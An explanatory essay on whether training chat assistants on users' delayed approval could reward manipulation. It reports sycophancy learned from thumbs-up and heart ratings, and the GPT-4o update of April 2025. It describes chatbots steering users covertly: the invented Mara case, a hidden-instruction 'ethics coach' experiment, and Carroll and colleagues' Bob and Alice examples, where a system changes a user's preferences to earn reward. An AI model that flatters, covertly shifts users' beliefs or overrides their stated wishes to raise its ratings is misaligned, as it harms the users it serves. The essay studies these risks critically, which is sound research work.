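# Manipulation by conversational AI that users still approve of in hindsight

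## What is retrospective endorsement, and why train an assistant on it?

Retrospective endorsement is a person's sincere approval of a past conversation and its effects on them, given days, weeks or months later. Developers train conversational assistants partly on people's opinions of the replies, and people mostly give those opinions on the spot, so an assistant can learn to flatter them. Asking the same people again some weeks later, when they know how the advice turned out, might reduce this flattery, but a conversation can also change the person who later judges it.

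### How an assistant learns from verdicts

A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts as a language model that has learned to continue text. Its developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning, which is roughly trial and error with scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely. These updates produce a policy, which is the rule by which the assistant chooses what to say. Nobody writes that rule down, so it depends on which kinds of response happened to score well.

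People cannot score every response that training produces, so developers collect a smaller number of human verdicts and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare candidate replies and pick the one they prefer. Verdicts can also come from ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team assembled a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. They trained a model to estimate, from the recent conversation and the reply, the probability that the reply would get a heart. They then used that probability as a reward, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

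Let *x* be the conversation so far and *y* a possible reply. The policy assigns the reply a probability π(*y* | *x*), the reward model gives it a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and training shifts π towards replies with a high *r*. No user takes part in that last step, which optimizes the policy for a prediction of somebody's approval. The resulting behaviour therefore depends heavily on which approval the reward model learned to predict and when the person gave it.

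A heart is an immediate rating, meaning one that a user gives during a conversation or at its end. The version of the model that Han and colleagues trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them in a live test. It also scored lower on the team's measures of helpfulness and safety, and its tone became bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, the model began ending chats with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart to end a chat warmly, so a warm goodbye is an easy way to get one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of running engaging chatbots in production, reports a similar problem with the thumbs-up button. Users press it during the pleasantries at the end of a chat and skip it when the assistant asks a clarifying question, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings gives a higher score to a long answer than to a useful question. The developers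 concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

### Why immediate ratings favour flattery

False optimism is harder to catch than a strange goodbye, which anyone who reads the transcripts will notice. At the end of a conversation, the user can judge the tone, the clarity and how they feel, but has very little to check the optimism against. Suppose someone asks whether a business plan is sound and is told it is brilliant. If the plan is bad, they have the same evidence as a person with a good plan who was told the same thing, so they will probably give the same rating. An accurate but discouraging answer will tend to be rated lower than either. Over many such ratings, a reward model learns to give warm, confident answers higher scores, though nobody intended that.

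The effect can build up across conversations that are each harmless. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that providers should offer assistants optimised for long-term well-being, describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling them once that the other person is probably just busy is a good reply. Repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and rating each reply separately will never penalise that delay.

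The best-known case in a deployed product came in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a small live trial suggested that users liked it. The trial that should have caught the problem relied on the same kind of in-the-moment approval as the training.

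### The case for asking later

A delayed rating is a user's verdict on a conversation, given days, weeks or months later. By then, a user who got help with a business plan has seen how some customers respond to it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result, and notes that some outcomes appear only later, as when a customer returns an item or cancels a booking. Waiting is a simple way to make checking possible.

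A delayed rating also depends less on the user's mood during the conversation. Someone who is furious with a colleague will give a high rating to an assistant that takes their side. A month later, they are more likely to rate the advice itself. Immediate ratings also capture almost no regret, because users have nothing to regret yet.

In principle, the training procedure changes little. Developers would keep the reward model and the policy but replace the label, so that the reward model predicts what the user will say in six weeks. If users tend to say "no" in June to flattery that felt good in April, the reward model will score flattery low, and the policy will stop producing it. Experiments on hindsight feedback have to determine how much a delay helps in practice, but the reasoning holds for transient influence, which wears off or is discovered by the user before they are asked.

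Measuring retrospective endorsement would cost much more than collecting thumbs-up ratings. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that diary studies and panels, the established ways of following people over time, scale badly. Late outcomes are also hard to trace to specific things a model did, because many other influences affect a user's life. Unlike a thumbs-up, which applies to one message, a report such as "My life is better than it was in April" doesn't identify what caused the improvement.

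### What the current proposals would measure

Several groups now want to train assistants on something more lasting than a user's approval of the next reply. Denton and colleagues at Google use "alignment myopia" to mean the assumption that what people prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time. They call for signals that cover days, months and years, but don't settle on a specific one.

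Anderson and colleagues come closest to proposing delayed ratings. They would send opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, use the answers first to evaluate models, and train on them only where researchers have validated the measure. For studies, they suggest existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, together with questions about the particular decision the user faced. For training, they describe three signals that require increasing resources. The first scores a single reply, for instance on whether it keeps emotional support separate from agreement. The second is a value model, which predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The third compares whole trajectories and ranks conversations that end in less regret or more clarity above those that leave the user wishing they had seen something sooner. Anderson and colleagues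 would offer all this in an optional mode where users can overrule the assistant's pushback, and they concede that follow-ups can be sparse and biased.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning from real conversations, but it uses quite different signals from retrospective endorsement. One method starts from messages in which users correct or refine their requests, which make up about 27 per cent of user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. The model rewrites its unsatisfactory answer in response to the complaint, and training then favours the rewrite over the original. The other method condenses a user's past conversations into a short description of preferences, a "persona", which a reward model uses to rank 64 candidate replies. The paper speaks of long-term history, by which it means a long record of past conversations,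 and neither method asks users later how things went. If earlier conversations had altered a user's preferences, the persona would include the altered preferences.

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, use a signal that arrives late. Their company, Slingshot AI, runs a mental-health chatbot called Ash. They trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours, including voicing an insight, agreeing, complaining and returning within a set number of days, and used a weighted mixture of such predictions to guide the chatbot's training. Returning is a late signal, but people return for many reasons, so it doesn't establish that they endorse the earlier conversation. In simulated dialogues, rewarding only user agreement produced 95 per cent of the full mixture's gain in predicted return. Zhu and colleagues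 treat this as a failure to guard against, which is why they use the mixture. The result also suggests that a late measurement can reward sycophancy as readily as an early one if it measures the wrong thing.

OpenAI has hinted at a similar approach. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published as it withdrew the update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction. In August 2025 it wrote that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. None of the systems built by Han, Jin or Zhu and their colleagues learned from users' later judgments of earlier conversations, so training on delayed ratings remains mostly a proposal.

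### Mara and Tom

Two invented cases show what such a rating would pick up.

Mara has quarrelled with her brother and asks an assistant about it. The assistant asks whether he has made her feel small before, and she remembers that he has. It does not ask about the times he was kind. Over a few evenings it calls this pattern contempt and tells Mara that she is someone who finally sees clearly. She stops speaking to her brother. Six weeks later she gets a message asking whether those conversations were good for her, and after thinking about it she answers yes.

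Tom drinks more than he wants to. The assistant asks what drinking gives him and how it hurts him, suggests that he see a doctor before he stops, and helps him plan the evenings he expects to be hard. He stops, and begins to think of himself as a person who doesn't drink. Six weeks later he gets the same message, and he too thinks about it and answers yes.

Mara's story goes beyond anything researchers have demonstrated, though parts of it have some support. Denton and colleagues cite emerging research in which sycophantic AI lowered people's sense of their own responsibility in a conflict and their willingness to repair the relationship. Broadly similar changes can last for weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal topics with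 an AI. Participants usually preferred to take such matters to close friends and family, but the preference was weaker among those with a sycophantic AI than among those with a neutral one. The difference was small, at 0.37 of a point on a seven-point scale, and persisted through all three weeks.

Both answers are sincere and fully count as retrospective endorsement, so they get the same label in the training data. A reward model also takes the transcripts as input, so it can learn that the two conversations differ. But because the labels are identical, it will learn that both are the kind of conversation users are later glad they had, and it will have no basis for scoring one below the other.

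The problem with a delayed rating is that the user has been partly shaped by what she is rating. Mara's case has everything that made the delay attractive. She has seen the outcome, her anger from the first evening has gone, and she has no regrets and regards the outcome as a liberation. But the rating comes from Mara as she is now, and the Mara who first typed the question might have been appalled to learn where it would lead.

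Discounting the verdict of everyone whom the conversation changed would exclude Tom, whose new view of himself is a large part of what went right. The difference between his case and Mara's has to lie in how the change came about. As a working definition, manipulation is influence that is hidden from the person or bypasses their judgement. The assistant steered Mara's memory in one direction without her noticing, and the flattering picture of herself made second thoughts feel like a return to blindness. Tom could see what the assistant was doing and why, and he could weigh it. Under this definition, the outcome doesn't determine whether someone was manipulated. The assistant manipulated Mara even if her brother really is contemptuous, and Tom may relapse without having been manipulated. Whether later approval can ever excuse the influence that produced it is a separate question, for which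 philosophers have proposed tests. Manipulative influence that still affects the user when they give the delayed rating is persistent manipulation.

Late ratings can also mislead for more ordinary reasons, which are easy to confuse with this one. People who regretted a conversation may have left the service, so the survey reaches only satisfied users. Zhu and colleagues cite survey burden and dropout bias as reasons they could not measure symptoms of depression at scale. A user may have forgotten what the assistant said and rate a vague impression. Tom might answer differently on the morning after a lapse than at the end of a good week. In each case, the recorded ratings differ from those the company would get if all users responded, remembered the conversation well and were asked on a fairly chosen date. Better surveys can narrow that gap, but they would not correct Mara's rating, because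 she replies promptly, on an ordinary day, with the transcript open, and reports exactly what she now believes.

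## How can a manipulated user still approve weeks later?

A manipulated user may no longer approve after six weeks. The effect may wear off, the facts may come out, or the user may keep the new opinion but resent the assistant for talking them into it. For the user to still approve sincerely, four conditions must all be met.

The manipulation has to change something that the user's later judgment depends on. A person's cognitive state is everything in them that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs, preferences, emotions and self-image. If an assistant invents a deadline to hurry someone into buying a bad phone, the buyer can still tell a bad phone from a good one and will give it a low rating after six weeks of use. If the assistant had also convinced them that every phone at that price freezes twice a day, they might give it a high rating after the same six weeks.

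The change then has to last until the user is asked whether they approve, and the user must not discover the manipulation in the meantime. Mara might discover it if her mother mentioned kindnesses that Mara had forgotten, or if Mara reread the transcript and noticed that the assistant had asked only for bad memories.

Finally, she has to regard the change as her own work or as an improvement. If she believes she worked out the truth about her brother by herself, she sees no influence to complain about, and even if she knows that the assistant pushed her, she may still be grateful.

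If each condition held for 70 per cent of the users who had met the previous ones, about 24 per cent of manipulated users would end up approving. That is a minority, but still many people for a product with millions of users. The conditions also make each other more likely. For example, Mara stopped speaking to her brother because of what the assistant had led her to believe, so she has since seen almost nothing of him that could change her mind.

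### Three routes to Mara's answer

One way this can happen is that the manipulation changes how the user interprets later evidence. Suppose that after the conversations Mara is 90 per cent sure that her brother holds her in contempt, and he then writes her a warm letter. Before the conversations, she would have thought such a letter four times as likely from a brother who respected her as from one who didn't. If she still thought so, the letter should lower her confidence to about 69 per cent, and a second should lower it to 36. But suppose the assistant has also told her that contemptuous people turn charming when they lose control of someone. She now thinks warm letters are equally likely either way, so she stays at 90 per cent however many he sends. Her reasoning is sound given what she believes, so asking her to think carefully before she answers would not help.

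False beliefs about one's own past are especially hard to expose because there is so little to check them against. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, an experiment published in *Psychological Science*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. Most did not come to believe it, but a significant minority did, although they had denied it at first. The researchers tracked the belief's effects on behaviour for up to four months. Mara's case differs in that a family rift is much more serious than a dislike of egg salad, and her memories of her brother are at least partly real, so the assistant only had to choose which ones she thought about.

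Mara could also approve without believing anything false about her brother, if she has undergone a preference shift, a change in what a person wants or values. Suppose that in April she valued closeness with her family above almost anything, and that weeks of praise for her independence led her to value independence more. In June she knows that her brother is often kind and that she has lost him, but thinks her independence was worth losing him. More evidence about him won't lower her rating much, because the rating no longer depends much on what he is like. It is also harder to call this a mistake, because somebody could in principle show her that a belief about her brother is false, but nobody could show her that a preference for independence is false.

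Finally, a user can still approve because doing so protects their self-image. If Mara decides that the conversations misled her, she has to accept that she was most gullible when she felt she was finally seeing clearly, and that she hurt her brother for no good reason. She avoids both conclusions by saying she still approves. This kind of approval may be more fragile than the other two kinds, because she might withdraw it if a friend gave her a way to change her mind without humiliation.

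Tom's approval can have the same three causes. He believes new things about what alcohol does to him, wants to spend his evenings differently, and would find it painful to think of himself as a drinker again.

### Mistaking a change for one's own

The condition that sounds least plausible is that people would mistake somebody else's change for their own. Psychologists have tested this quite directly. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

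Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps on the spot, and at most 26 per cent when everything they mentioned afterwards is counted. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made. Raters who didn't know which explanations were which found these as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had, which cannot have been the reason for their original choice. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

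Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so the result might not carry over to things that matter to them. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested this during a Swedish general election. They secretly altered people's answers to a survey on the issues that divided the two main coalitions, and participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the alterations. The team told participants about the alterations soon afterwards, so the experiment could not show whether any new opinions would have lasted.

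In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before telling participants that some of their survey answers had been altered. In the first of two experiments, 140 people at Lund University marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to return Swedish schools to state control. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct anything that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered answers. Everybody read the displayed answers aloud, and half of the participants also had to explain them.

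All participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more about a week after that. When people had accepted an altered answer, 73 per cent of their new ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from their original opinion after a few minutes, and 41 per cent were on that side after a week. In the second experiment, with 232 people, the figures were 67 and 47 per cent.

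Those percentages overstate the effect, because people tended to accept alterations on issues where they had been less sure. Since the answers to alter were chosen at random, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones. On a 100-point scale, the alterations shifted opinions by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. So between a third and three-fifths of the shift remained, even though nobody had argued for the new position.

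When people accepted an alteration, their immediate shift was about ten points larger if they had to explain their answers, and there was no clear sign that the extra shift faded faster. The experimenter only asked why they held the view, so the participants were persuading themselves. An ordinary chat can be uncomfortably similar. An assistant that asks Mara what her brother's behaviour shows about him is inviting her to build the case herself, and six weeks later she will remember the case as hers. People who did better on a short test of reflective reasoning caught more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

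Other researchers have not always found lasting effects. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) also used swapped faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. According to Strandberg and colleagues, that study found a change in preferences at first but none a week later. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, contrary to the Swedish result. Their participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration. If that holds more widely, a manipulated user might say they approve but feel less sure of it than usual.

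Memory can add to the effect. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000), people chose between options such as two job candidates, each with good and bad features. When they later recalled which feature belonged to which option, they tended to credit the good ones to the option they had chosen and the bad ones to the one they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice-supportive memory. It may not require a real choice, since Strandberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which accepting a swapped choice altered people's later memory of what they had chosen. Mara chose to stop speaking to her brother, so by June she may remember more slights and fewer kindnesses than she did in April, even if the assistant has said nothing more about him.

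Losing her brother may also make her more likely to approve. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, an experiment on effort justification, Aronson and Mills (1959) recruited 63 college women for a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, some read a much milder list, and some read nothing. They all then listened to a recording of the group, which the researchers had made as dull as they could. The women who had done the embarrassing reading rated the discussion and the people in it more highly than the others did. The usual explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to have suffered for something worthless, so they come to value it more. This effect could be stronger for her, since losing a brother is much worse than a few minutes of embarrassment.

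That explanation draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, and at least one large study failed to confirm a prediction of that theory. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated another classic test, in which people write an essay against their own opinion, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. The theory predicts that attitudes shift more when people feel free to refuse. Writing the essay did shift attitudes, but by about as much when the researchers simply assigned it as when they stressed that people could refuse. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the 1959 study of 63 students, though it doesn't refute effort justification, which rests on different experiments.

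There is even less evidence on self-image. *Depolarizing American voters* used false feedback on survey answers to make people in the United States see themselves as more open to the candidate they opposed. The researchers think participants inferred what sort of person they were from what seemed to be their own answers. They claim only that the effect holds "at least momentarily", so the study supports the first step of the self-image route but doesn't show whether the change lasts.

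### How long does influence by an AI last?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Mara's situation, because it tested a chatbot that hid what it was trying to do. Fifty-three people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, each rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot posed as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and discussed the case, with secret instructions to move the rating. For the other four, a different chatbot made small talk about things like whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all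 eight scenarios once more.

Under its secret instructions, the chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Only 26 of the 47 had given any rating that led the chatbot to argue for strictness, so Teng and colleagues analysed those 26 separately.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
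| Chatbot argued for leniency (same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk (same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (all 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Five minutes of conversation moved people's moral judgements in whichever direction the chatbot pushed, and the judgements had not moved back two weeks later. The paper describes the effect as strengthening, but the differences between the second and third ratings are well within the range expected by chance.

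The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, but ratings tend to drift there anyway because of regression to the mean. Someone who rates a scenario 8 today is more likely to be above their usual rating than below it, so their next rating will probably be lower. The flat averages for small talk do not rule out this drift, because they combine high first ratings, which drift down, with low ones, which drift up.

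To address this problem, Teng and colleagues split the small-talk scenarios into those with ratings that started above 5 and those with ratings that started below. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the few minutes of conversation, but the ratings the chatbot targeted did, so there was probably an immediate effect. Some of it may have come simply from discussing the scenario, because every chatbot that discussed one also tried to push its rating in one direction.

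The lasting effect is much less certain. Between the second and third rounds, ratings in the small-talk scenarios fell significantly where they had started above 5 and rose a little where they had started below 5. The targeted ratings held their new level over the same two weeks, which Teng and colleagues interpret as persistence. But this also means that the gap between the targeted and small-talk ratings was narrowing. The paper doesn't compare the whole change from first rating to last with the change in small-talk scenarios that started at a similar level, which would show how much of the chatbot's influence remained.

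It does report an overall persuasion score, which was still higher for the targeted scenarios than for small talk after two weeks (0.158 against 0.030), but that score has the same weakness. For the targeted scenarios it counts movement in the chatbot's direction, which is always towards the middle, while for small talk it counts any upward movement. Natural drift therefore raises the score for the targeted scenarios but partly cancels out for small talk.

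The paper also concludes that participants were unaware of the influence. Its evidence is that ratings of how likeable and how convincing each chatbot was did not differ significantly between the persuader and the small-talk partner. But a person can find a chatbot pleasant and reasonably convincing and still notice that it keeps steering the conversation one way. Nobody asked participants directly whether they had noticed any steering, or whether they were glad to have changed their minds. The experiment therefore shows at most that judgements had changed two weeks later, not whether participants endorsed the change or thought of it as their own.

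In the same experiment, the chatbot also modestly shifted how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, but this overall effect had disappeared after two weeks. The instructions had targeted immorality ratings and never mentioned punishment, so influence may last longer on the question a conversation is about. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may outlast human persuasion, and cite work in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. But conforming to a group's opinion is different from considering reasons for five minutes, and the Swedish students kept some of their altered opinions for a week with no AI involved.

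Better evidence that a conversation with an AI can change someone's mind for months comes from a case where the change was for the good. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes an experiment in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent and was still down two months later. The conversations also weakened belief in other conspiracy theories that hadn't been discussed. The control group were believers too, so ordinary drift should have affected both groups alike, a safeguard that Teng's two-week result lacks.

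*Science*, which published the study, has since issued a warning about it. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the team applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error put stray rows into the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The corrected data still show a reduction of roughly 20 per cent that persists at two months. Only the first experiment had follow-ups, at ten days and two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist outside the team, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

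If the people in this study later said they were glad of the conversation, most of us would think they were right. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes a follow-up paper in which participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the chatbot's rational, evidence-based approach. They knew they had been influenced and approved of how it was done. Choice blindness is a reason for some caution, since people can confidently explain a change by something that didn't cause it. But these conversations consisted largely of evidence, so the participants' explanation is also the most likely one.

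The team has since tested the chatbot on theories about events that had only just happened. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 American adults, one run days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the other shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants talked to the chatbot, read a fact sheet with 15 sourced points, or chatted about cats and dogs. The research suggests that a single conversation could also make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events. If so, a conversation can affect how someone judges events that happen after it, which is the kind of change the belief route requires.

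Political persuasion seems to fade more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) recontacted people a month after GPT-4o had argued with them about a political issue and found that roughly two-fifths of the original shift remained. Strandberg and colleagues found a similar result after a week, though the methods are too different for a close comparison. A partial effect may or may not alter a delayed rating, depending on how close the user was to changing their verdict. Mara would probably still say yes if her confidence that her brother is contemptuous fell from 90 to 70 per cent.

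Much less is known about how long influence lasts when it works against the user, partly because of research ethics. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it or promoting risky investments. The researchers measured beliefs before and directly after the conversation, then told everyone about the incentives. Ethically they had little choice, but it means that a survey of the same people six weeks later would not show how an unsuspecting user rates the conversation. To learn that, researchers would have to delay the explanation, as Strandberg and colleagues did for a week, and leave people with the effects in the meantime. That is much easier to justify when a study influences opinions about who should run Swedish schools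 than when it influences how someone handles a quarrel with a brother.

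## Why would training on later approval reward changing the user?

An assistant trained on delayed ratings can raise its score by having conversations that users will be glad of, or by changing users so that they are glad of the conversations they had. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modeled this kind of situation mathematically to work out when changing the user increases the reward.

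### A model in which the user can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, in which a system acts, the world changes, and the system receives a reward. The reward function stays fixed. That suits chess, because no move can change what counts as winning, but a conversation can change what a person counts as a good conversation. Carroll and colleagues therefore let the reward depend on the user's cognitive state and let the system's actions change that state. Their dynamic-reward model has five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩:

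- *S* is the set of states the world can be in, such as whether Mara and her brother are on speaking terms.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the user can be in. A single one of these is written θ (theta).
- *A* is the set of actions open to the system, such as the replies it could send.
- *T* gives the probability of each possible next world state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
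- *R*(θ, *s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to one step, in which the world was in state *s*, the system took action *a*, and the world ended up in state *s*′.

A person can score the same step differently at different times. Mara might give opposite scores in April and June to the reply that called her brother contemptuous. She can also score steps that happened while she was in a different cognitive state, as she does when she gives a delayed rating.

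People also change without any help from an assistant, so the model needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues use a no-contact baseline, which is how the user's cognitive state would have developed without the system. Suppose Mara had a 5 per cent chance of deciding by herself that her brother was contemptuous, and talking to the assistant raised it to 60 per cent. The assistant's policy has then influenced her. In symbols, a policy π influences the user if

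P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | no contact),

where P is the probability of a whole sequence of cognitive states. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that gets the best possible score on it influences the user.

These definitions cover good influence as well as bad, so the assistant that helped Tom stop drinking influenced him too. They also cover side effects, where the assistant has no plan to change the user but all the best-scoring policies happen to do so.

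### Whose standards count

To train a policy, developers need a single total score for each interaction, so they have to settle which version of the user does the scoring. For an interaction of *h* steps, numbered *t* = 0 to *h* − 1, three natural choices are:

| Objective | Total score (summed over all steps) | Whose standards it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(θₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) | For each step, those the user holds at that step |
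| Initial reward | Σ *R*(θ₀, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) | For every step, those the user held at the start |
| Final reward | Σ *R*(θₕ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) | For every step, those the user holds at the end |

The formulas differ only in the θ that does the scoring.

A delayed rating is closest to final reward, because one late version of the user judges everything that happened. Carroll and colleagues make this comparison for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given to a whole conversation when it ends. If the rating is delayed another six weeks, a later version of the user gives it, but the judgments of earlier versions still don't count.

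The match depends on strong assumptions. The transcript has to reveal enough about the user's cognitive state, different people in the same state have to change in the same way, and training has to cover the kinds of people who will later use the assistant. If these assumptions fail, the reward model learns a mixture of many people's standards at many different times. Carroll and colleagues expect this mixture to create bad incentives too, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it weighted those standards correctly.

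The argument for final reward, as for delayed ratings, is that people tend to understand their lives better in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues reply that this reasoning leaves out the system's effect on what people come to think. They call final reward "carte blanche for influence incentives" because it gives no weight to what the user thought at the start.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

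In their main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores the content at −100 and being left alone at +10. Seeing the content makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and he then scores the content at +100 and being left alone at −100. Whenever the system does nothing, he is in his natural state by the next step.

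Bob starts in his natural state. These are the totals if the system always leaves him alone or always shows him the content:

| Steps | Left alone (all three objectives) | Shown content, real-time reward | Shown content, final reward | Shown content, initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob initially lowers the system's total reward. He hates the first piece of content and scores it at −100. He loves the second, which brings the total back to zero, but leaving him alone would have earned 20 points by then. After the third, influencing him has earned more than leaving him alone, and for any longer interaction the best policy is to make him a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

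Under final reward, influencing the user is rewarded after a single step, because the person looking back is already a conspiracy theorist and gives +100 to the action that made him one.

If natural Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could give the content a much lower score, such as −1,000. Under real-time reward, this would help for a while, since influencing him would not produce a net gain until the thirteenth step. But Carroll and colleagues point out that converted Bob could exaggerate his scores too, and each could keep raising the stakes to outweigh the other forever. Under final reward, natural Bob's score makes no difference however low it is, because a system that leaves him converted is judged only by converted Bob's score.

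### Users who are easier to please

Bob's conversion is so drastic that any friend of his would notice. Carroll and colleagues' other example is much closer to what a real assistant might do. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing people's worries about their health leaves them more satisfied than constantly encouraging them to eat well. So it soothes Alice and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. She endorses the change, although the Alice who made the original request might be horrified by it.

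A survey would not detect any problem with Alice's answer. She knows what she eats, has no regrets, and now values the guilt-free eating the assistant has given her. The assistant changed what would satisfy her because that was easier than giving her what she had asked for.

The same thing can happen in settings that don't involve persuasion. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person cooking together in a video game, where each soup takes three onions and one plate. The person starts out enjoying only carrying plates, but comes to like whichever job they do. Three onion deliveries give more chances for enjoyment than one plate delivery, so a robot that maximises final reward has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up, starts carrying onions and comes to enjoy it.

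Influence can earn a system more reward even when every version of the user would rather be left alone. In another of the paper's examples, a person in one cognitive state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In a more generous state, the same person scores these at 25 and 20. Influence still earns more real-time reward, because the generous version gives higher scores for everything. Carroll and colleagues use the example to criticise real-time reward, but final reward has the same flaw. In a single step, influence earns 20 points from the generous version, while doing nothing earns 5 from the original one. An assistant trained on delayed ratings could therefore earn higher ratings by making people more grateful or lowering their expectations, without helping them any better.

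### How far ahead training looks

All this depends partly on the optimisation horizon, the number of steps that count towards the score. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time reward in the simplest case, where the user has two possible cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, and the change can't be undone. They show that a long enough horizon will create an influence incentive if an influenced user gives even slightly higher scores per step, on average over the long run, than the system could ever get without influence.

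Changing someone lowers the reward once, but the benefit goes on forever. If the change loses 1,000 points and then adds one point per step, the gains make up for the loss after about a thousand steps. The theorem doesn't apply to Bob, who recovers when the system leaves him alone, but his totals under real-time reward follow the same pattern.

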